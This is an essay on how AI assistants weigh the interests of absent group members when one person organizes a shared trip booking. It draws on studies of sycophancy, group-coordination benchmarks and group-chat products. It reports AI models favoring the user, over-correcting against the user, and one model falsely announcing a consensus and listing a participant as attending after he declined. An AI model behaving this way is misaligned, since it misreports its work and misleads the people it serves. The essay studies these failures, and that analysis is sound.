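They then showed each model the verdict that a fresh copy of it gave when the two sides had labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 adopted this blind verdict in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%. This reduced favoritism more than any instruction had, but some remained because the models were more likely to overrule a blind verdict that went against the user. Ana should therefore accept the blind recommendation without asking an assistant that knows who she is to reconsider it.

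Other results are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that "they believe" drew less agreement than "I believe". In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models went along with the narrator's reading of an ambiguous social situation in 13 of 36 first-person accounts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, but these are small numbers.

The newest evidence suggests that the check may often find nothing. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, retold Reddit conflicts in the third person and recorded whether the models assigned the writer more or less blame. On their scale, 0.5 means the retelling made no overall difference, and values above 0.5 mean the model favored the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. Isley and colleagues warn that the result covers only a user's position in a moral conflict,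 but it is still a good reason to save the rewording for expensive bookings.

A changed recommendation doesn't prove favoritism either, since models also change their answers for trivial reasons. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), 22.8% of verdicts differed depending on whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions with equal authority, allowed for this by comparing the effect of changing the framing with the effect of paraphrasing. On a scale from 0 for identical sets of answers to 1 for sets with no overlap, changes in framing averaged 0.283 and paraphrases 0.032. Ana could do a rough version by running her original request a few times with slightly different wording. If the assistant recommends the river flat in only some of those runs, a switch to the courtyard flat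 is weak evidence of favoritism.

Rewording also can't correct any mistakes in what Ana says about her friends.

The model can also be made to consider the opposite case before it answers. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) measured how much six models' answers to debatable questions depended on which answer the user hinted at. They then gave the models ten worked examples of a five-step routine in which the model identifies what the user is suggesting, works out its answer under the opposite suggestion, reasons from general knowledge, answers as if the user had suggested nothing, and then decides. This reduced the effect of the hint to near zero in most models. They also tested whether Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence, and it did. Ana could ask what the assistant would have recommended if Chloe had sent the list, but nobody has tested that question, and a single sentence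 may do less than ten worked examples.

How Ana asks about the shortlist also matters. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to call a cat. On average, the models agreed that an option was the better choice 24 percentage points more often when the user first said they had settled on it than when the question was neutral. All but one of the models showed this effect. "Which of these three suits the four of us best?" is therefore a safer question than "I've settled on the river flat, is it the best one?"

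### Before anyone pays

An assistant should show what each option on the shortlist would mean for each person. For the river flat with the terrace at 155 euros, this could look as follows:

| Member | What the flat means for them |
| --- | --- |
| Ana | The terrace she likes, at 65 euros below her preferred price |
| Ben | 35 euros above his preferred price |
| Chloe | 5 euros above her limit |
| Dev | 15 euros above his preferred price, breakfast ingredients unknown |

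The table shows Ana that Chloe can't come, which she could miss if she saw only a lovely flat for ten euros more than the group's average. There is little evidence for this check, but in the MyFoodGRS restaurant test, help reconciling members' wishes seemed more useful than help guessing them. The main danger is false precision. An assistant that writes "Ben: 7 out of 10" has made the number up, so it should keep to facts it can look up, such as whether the price is within someone's limit.

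Finally, the assistant should list what nobody has confirmed, not just sound cautious. In 63 of 72 replies in *What Did They Mean?*, models hedged with words like "maybe" but still built the whole reply around one interpretation. If the assistant writes "nobody has asked the host about nuts" instead of "breakfast should be fine for Dev", Ana knows to ask the host. If she can't find out in time, she can pick a flat that works either way, such as one without breakfast, or one she can cancel.

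Ana also shouldn't assume that an assistant will take more care because she says the booking is final. Seo and colleagues told models that their answer was for a very important project, or that the user had already submitted theirs. Varying the stakes or consequences changed accuracy by at most four percentage points. The study tested factual questions, not bookings, but it still seems safer for Ana to ask outright for the list of unknowns.

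### Objections

People use an assistant to save effort, and Ana may switch to another one if hers questions her about every dinner. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies agents with a limit on how often they may interrupt the user. The calculation above also limits questions, because most small orders justify one or none. But it should include the time the three friends spend answering Ana's texts, so a question needs a somewhat stronger justification than it would with a single user.

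Ana may also feel accused, because "Have the others agreed to that?" can sound as if the assistant suspects her of spending her friends' money. Tactful phrasing helps, and the assistant can be tactful and still ask the question. Isley and colleagues had 200 people compare replies telling someone they were in the wrong with versions that gave the same verdict more receptively, for example by acknowledging the person's view. For replies written by people, the receptive version scored 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and participants thought the person would be more likely to listen to it. The gain was only 0.13 points for replies written by models, which were already more receptive.

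Isley and colleagues also found that when they told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, it began to favor the user, and its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When it settled its verdict first and reworded the reply afterward, the score was 0.48. An assistant should therefore decide what it needs to know before it considers how to ask politely. It may also help to ask every organizer the same question, as a waiter asks every table about allergies.

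A question leaves the decision with Ana and her friends, even if it seems paternalistic to critics who say that adults don't need software to look after them. Dong and colleagues say that users should be able to decline questions or go ahead without them. If Ana declines, the assistant can choose something she can cancel and state what it has assumed. It would be more paternalistic for the assistant to guess what the absent members need. For example, if Ana mentions that Chloe is a student and the assistant stops showing flats above 80 euros without saying so, it has made a decision for Chloe that she might resent.

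Privacy is a more serious problem, because every check that protects the absent members puts more information about them into a chat they didn't choose. Dong and colleagues recommend collecting no more than necessary. The search needs only "nobody can pay more than 150" and "no nuts at breakfast", without names or reasons. In the table of what each person gets, Ana can call her friends Person B, C and D, which also works for the rewording check. But in a group of four, if Ana does the asking, she will still learn whose limit it is.

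Finally, paying attention to the others may bias the assistant against Ana. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favor, it began to favor the other side. Bhalla and Gligorić found that a similar instruction made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus over-correct and made a Llama model more sycophantic. Even their five-step routine pushed Claude Haiku, which already leaned against the user, further in that direction. In Parikh's study, many newer models agreed with a choice less often when the user added "right?" to it. But resisting that phrase doesn't make a model impartial, since 103 of the 106 models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?".

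It is therefore better to leave out instructions such as "don't favor me" and rely on the neutral list, which can reveal a bias in either direction. Suppose Ana's reports are accurate and the assistant aims for about 134 euros when she writes "I", but 145 when the list says "Ana". The assistant then gave her only half the weight of each of her friends when she wrote "I", and she would be right to use the second result.

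## Asking the absent members directly

Ana can only tell the assistant what she knows or takes the trouble to find out. Ben, Chloe and Dev could instead answer for themselves, either through short private forms or in a group chat with the assistant. Ana could also send them a draft booking and ask for objections. If one of them is unreachable, the assistant could simulate that person's answer.

Chen and colleagues found few tested remedies of any kind in their review, and no experiment seems to have compared these four on a real group booking. The table shows how each should, in principle, affect the three sources of organizer privilege.

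| Method | Inaccurate reports | Partiality toward Ana | Absence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private form | Removes them for whatever the form asks | Leaves it, since Ana still gives the instructions | Leaves it once the search begins |
| Shared chat | Removes most of them | Reduces it, though frequent writers may gain | Removes it for those who take part |
| Draft for objections | Corrects those that members notice | Leaves it in the choice of draft | Reduces it, since members can object but not search |
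| Simulated stand-in | Removes them only if the person supplied the answers | Leaves it | Leaves it |

### A form, then a shortlist

The form can be very short. It might ask what each person would like to pay, what price would be too high for them to come, and what needs the flat and the food have to meet. If the answers go straight to the assistant, Ana no longer reports the others' preferences, so she can't project her own taste onto them. An impartial assistant would then aim for 145 euros instead of 163.75. An assistant that counted Ana double would aim for 160, but Chloe's limit would keep it to 150.

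However, people fill in the form before they have seen any flats, and Ben had no opinion about courtyards until he saw one. Ana alone would still answer every follow-up question and pick from the shortlist.

A form also makes it tempting to exaggerate. If Ana expects the assistant to average the answers, she can write 400 euros instead of 220 and raise the average from 145 to 190. One remedy is to use the second-highest answer, here Dev's 140. Ana then gains nothing by writing 400, and Ben and Chloe gain nothing by writing less than they mean. But this rule ignores how far apart the answers are, and it doesn't stop anyone from inventing a hard limit.

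Sending absent members a draft plan catches different mistakes than asking them questions, because nobody has to guess beforehand which details will matter. Suppose Ana sends each friend the details of the river flat: Friday to Monday, 155 euros per person per night, breakfast included, no refunds after Thursday. Chloe notices the price, Dev asks about the breakfast, and Ben suggests going from Sunday to Wednesday.

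But Ana chose the draft. As in Romer and Rosenthal's budget votes, people who can only approve or reject a proposal may accept something they like less than other options. Ben won't object to the river flat, because he hasn't seen the courtyard flat he would prefer. If Ana sends all three flats from the earlier shortlist and asks for scores, the courtyard flat wins. For most trips, a form about limits followed by a shortlist probably gives the best results for the effort, since each friend only has to send two short replies.

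### How well assistants run a shared chat

A shared chat could remove more of the organizer's advantage than a form or a draft, if the assistant can keep track of everyone. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 650 trips within China for groups of two to six. It used real places, ticket prices and anonymized traveler profiles, but a language model played each traveler.

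Each simulated traveler has a hidden table of preferences on topics like budget, transport, sights and food, sorted into what they insist on, would like, would rather avoid and refuse. They mention one to three of these preferences at the start. After that, they mostly stay quiet unless the assistant addresses them or a suggestion conflicts with something they feel strongly about.

The benchmark keeps three tables per traveler. One holds the original wishes, one holds what the assistant believes the traveler wants, and one holds the wishes after any compromises. If a traveler agrees to take the train, the software updates the compromise table out of the assistant's sight, and the assistant has to learn of the change from the traveler's reply. Completeness is the share of the wishes in the compromise table that the assistant recorded correctly:

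C = 100 · (wishes recorded correctly) / (wishes there were to record)

To measure fairness, the benchmark first gives each traveler a satisfaction score uᵢ. Meeting a strong wish adds two points and violating a strong refusal subtracts two, while milder preferences count for one. Fairness compares the least and most satisfied travelers:

F = 100 · min(uᵢ) / max(uᵢ)

This ratio can be misleading. A plan that gives everyone two points scores 100, while a plan that gives one person five and everyone else ten scores 50, even though every traveler is better off under the second plan. The fairness score is therefore more useful when read alongside average satisfaction.

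| Model | Completeness (%) | Fairness | Average satisfaction (points) | Valid plans (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64 | 54.2 | 10.47 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31 | 48.1 | 7.21 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31 | 52.1 | 9.66 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30 | 44.9 | 8.63 | 12 |

The poor figures for valid plans matter least for Ana. A valid plan has to pass nine checks, including one for transport between every pair of stops, and missing local transport was the most common error. An assistant could fail that check and still find a flat that suits four people.

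Completeness matters more. Three of these four models recorded less than a third of what the travelers wanted. GPT-5.1, which ran without the extended reasoning the others used, talked for more rounds than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but recorded half as much as it did. Another language model still rated the quality of GPT-5.1's process at 85 out of 100, so a friendly, well-run conversation is weak evidence that the assistant has understood everyone.

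The assistants did worse with larger groups. DeepSeek's completeness fell from 76% for pairs to 57% for groups of six, and fairness across the models fell from about 75 to about 35. The assistants also rarely negotiated. In about two-thirds of the trips, no traveler agreed to any compromise.

Muses-Bench has a simpler coordination task, in which an assistant must find a meeting time for several simulated colleagues. In half of the 216 cases, the colleagues all give their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask for some of it. GLM-5.3, the best of the 26 models that Yang and colleagues tested, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. Its success rate was 85.2% when it had everyone's availability at the start and 75% when it had to ask.

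Some models chose a time before everyone had replied, or ignored the replies. In one case, Llama-3-70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30. A participant called Rupert replied that he could only do 11:00 or 14:00 that day because of system maintenance. The model announced a consensus on 10:30, told Rupert it had found a time that worked for him, and listed him as attending. If an assistant did this to Chloe, it would book her into a flat she had just said she couldn't afford.

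Llama-3-70B is an old model, and newer ones do better. OpenAI's models improved from 53.5% for GPT-5.1 to 59.7% for GPT-5.2, 64.4% for GPT-5.4 and 68.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the models in both benchmarks have since been replaced, so today's assistants probably do better than these scores. The results also depend on which model plays the colleagues. Success fell by 3 to 28 percentage points when Yang et al. used a weaker one.

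### Deciding whom to ask, and what

*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) tested assistants that choose whom to contact. The study simulated organizations of 2 to 20 people who each held different documents. One person asked a question, and the assistant had to message colleagues to find the answer.

The best assistant, running on GPT-4 Turbo, scored 54.8 out of 100. On average, it contacted 89% of the people it needed to, but only 61% of the people it contacted were needed. A version told to forward the original question once to everyone scored 34.6, and a version that contacted nobody scored 19.2. The models date from 2024, so the comparison between strategies is more useful than the scores.

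The better strategy also used fewer messages than asking everybody. With three friends, Ana's assistant hardly needs to choose whom to contact, but it does need to choose its questions. In a quarter of the 40 failures that Jhamtani and colleagues examined, the assistant had asked a question so badly worded or so specific that the people it contacted thought they had nothing relevant. If an assistant asks Dev whether he is vegetarian, he will say no and may never mention the nuts.

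### Hearing from everyone isn't enough

Even if everybody speaks, the group may not use what its members say. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each person saw only some of the 30 facts about the cities, selected to make the second-best city look best. The group could identify the best city only by pooling what its members knew. Each group had ten minutes to chat, with either no help, a reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator.

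The AI facilitator got members to contribute more. Its groups mentioned 2.9 more facts than unaided groups, and every member contributed something new in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of unaided ones. It addressed members individually in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

But only 23% of the groups with an AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the AI-facilitated groups had simply counted the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. So at least 40% of these groups mentioned enough to identify the best city but chose another.

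Chloe's limit is easier to use than those facts, because an assistant can apply it as a rule without weighing it against anything. Ben's preference for quiet is more likely to be overlooked. Even if he mentions it in the chat, the group could still come to favor the river flat because Ana proposed it first.

Chloe might also keep quiet in a shared chat. In *Can You Say This for Me?*, Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026) gave people in face-to-face discussions a headset that let them privately choose a point for a virtual character to say aloud without naming them. Half of the 16 participants said they had used it to raise a point they didn't say themselves, compared with three for an anonymous text board. The study is tiny, but it supports offering Chloe a private form even if the group has a chat. In a group of four friends, though, the others would soon work out who had made an anonymous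 remark about money.

### What group-chat products do

ChatGPT briefly offered a shared chat of the kind Ana's friends could use. It launched in November 2025, but according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a new one since July 9, 2026. Existing chats are read-only in the UK, and members elsewhere can keep writing for now. Microsoft is also withdrawing group chats from its Copilot assistant, citing a focus on "streamlined, high-quality interactions" in its *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*.

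ChatGPT's version had some good protections for absent members. People had to accept an invitation, and OpenAI didn't let the assistant use anyone's personal memory or form new memories from the chat, so it couldn't use what it remembered about Ana's spending habits to guess what Ben hadn't said. However, if Ana invited her friends into an existing conversation, ChatGPT copied it into the group chat, so her description of the trip would come first. Members could remove anyone except the chat's creator.

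In a *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that under the memory rule, ChatGPT treated the creator "like a stranger instead of the central user". The user proposed automatically loading only the creator's memory. This would have been convenient for the creator, but it would have restored some organizer privilege in a chat where everyone could speak.

In Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat app, people can still add Copilot to a group chat. The person who writes a prompt can review the answer and reject it before the group sees it. If the answer may draw on that person's memory, Microsoft requires their approval before sharing it. This protects Ana's privacy, but it would also let her discard a recommendation for the courtyard flat without her friends knowing.

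Meta puts its assistant inside existing chats, and WhatsApp promotes it for finding a restaurant that everyone in a group can agree on. According to an Instagram help page from 2024 or earlier, Meta AI reads only the messages addressed to it, and everyone in the chat sees both the question and the answer. The fact-checking site Factly found a similar rule for WhatsApp, where the assistant can also read messages that people deliberately share with it. A more recent article on longform.social reports that Meta now refers to "relevant messages" without specifying how many, so the rule may have changed.

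The older rule protects privacy, but it leaves the assistant working from one member's account even when the whole group is in the chat. Suppose Chloe tells her three friends there that 150 euros is her limit, and Ana then asks Meta AI to suggest a flat. The assistant receives Ana's request but not Chloe's message.

WhatsApp groups can block Meta AI with the Advanced Chat Privacy setting. The digital-rights group EFF explains that administrators can reserve control of this setting for themselves, so if Ana runs the group, she may be the only one who can decide whether the assistant takes part.

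### Simulating someone who can't be reached

Anthony Jameson's Travel Decision Forum, described in 2004, was a prototype for friends who wanted to plan a holiday together but couldn't meet. Each member entered their preferences. When one of them later discussed a compromise, animated characters reacted to proposals on behalf of the others. Jameson also discussed how to combine preferences so that members gain nothing by exaggerating, as the second-highest-price rule above does.

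The characters used preferences that the real people had supplied. A language model can simulate someone who has supplied none, but the simulation is a much weaker basis for a decision.

Tests of such simulations have had mixed results. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their "digital twins" across 19 studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins also drew on extensive data about each person, which Ana's assistant doesn't have.

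Jhamtani and colleagues replaced one simulated colleague with a real person in 100 of their cases. The assistant scored fairly similarly with each, 50 with the real person and 44 with the simulated one. But the simulated colleagues had the documents they needed to answer from, so the result suggests only that a stand-in can pass on what it has been told. The test did not require it to work out an unknown spending limit.

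If the assistant builds a stand-in for Chloe from Ana's description, it will repeat Ana's mistakes. Ana reported that Chloe would like to pay 130 euros, so the stand-in will produce a figure of about 130, and Ana may take this as confirmation. A stand-in could still suggest useful questions, such as whether the price includes cleaning, but it shouldn't approve a booking.

### What asking costs

Each message to an absent member interrupts that person. Jhamtani and colleagues warn that too many requests from AI systems could overwhelm people, and suggest that a cautious assistant could get its user's approval before sending each one.

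The earlier calculation about when to ask Ana also works for a form. Suppose a form uncovers 90% of the hard requirements she hasn't reported, while asking her uncovers half. With the other figures unchanged, the form has a 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 4.5% chance of preventing a loss for each friend. Across all three friends, the expected saving is 0.135 times the loss per person, which is about 101 euros for the non-refundable villa at 750 euros each and about two euros for a 15-euro pizza. If the form takes each friend two euros' worth of time, it is clearly worth sending for the villa but not for the pizza, leaving allergies aside.

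Chloe also never agreed to deal with an assistant. If it texts her, she learns that Ana has given her number to a company she didn't choose. It is better for Ana to send the link herself, explain who will see the answers, and let anyone who dislikes the form reply to her directly.

A form hides Chloe's limit from her friends only if the assistant also keeps it private. In another Muses-Bench task, simulated colleagues tried to get restricted information from an assistant, sometimes by falsely claiming permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 but gave people with permission what they asked for only about 60% of the time. The safest approach is to give the assistant that talks to Ana only the limits, without names.

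### When someone doesn't reply

Ana will always answer her own form, so missing replies tend to increase her influence. If the assistant averages the answers it has and *r* friends have replied, Ana's answer has a weight of 1/(1 + r). If Chloe doesn't reply, the average rises from 145 to 160 euros. If only Dev replies, it is 180, and if nobody does, it is Ana's 220.

A fairer method is to fill each gap with the average of the other friends' replies, leaving out Ana's. If Chloe doesn't reply, the assistant uses 130 for her, the average of Ben's 120 and Dev's 140. The price becomes 152.50, and Ana again has a quarter of the influence. But this price is still above Chloe's limit, which only she knows and which no average of other people's wishes can reveal.

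How to interpret a member's silence depends on what it would commit them to. If Ben doesn't say whether he wants a balcony, the others can reasonably decide without him. If Dev doesn't answer the food question, the assistant should record "unknown" rather than "no allergies" and avoid a fixed menu. If Chloe doesn't respond to a price, she hasn't agreed to pay it, unless the group had already set a rule that silence means yes.

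Ana should set a deadline and send one reminder, preferably as a personal message, since Chloe may have ignored an unfamiliar link. After that, one friend's silence shouldn't delay the trip. The fairest default is to book somewhere fairly cheap with free cancellation and keep Chloe's place open until the cancellation deadline. If everything suitable is non-refundable, Ana can book for the people who have agreed, ideally somewhere with room for a fourth. She can also book for all four straight away, provided she covers Chloe's share if Chloe can't come.
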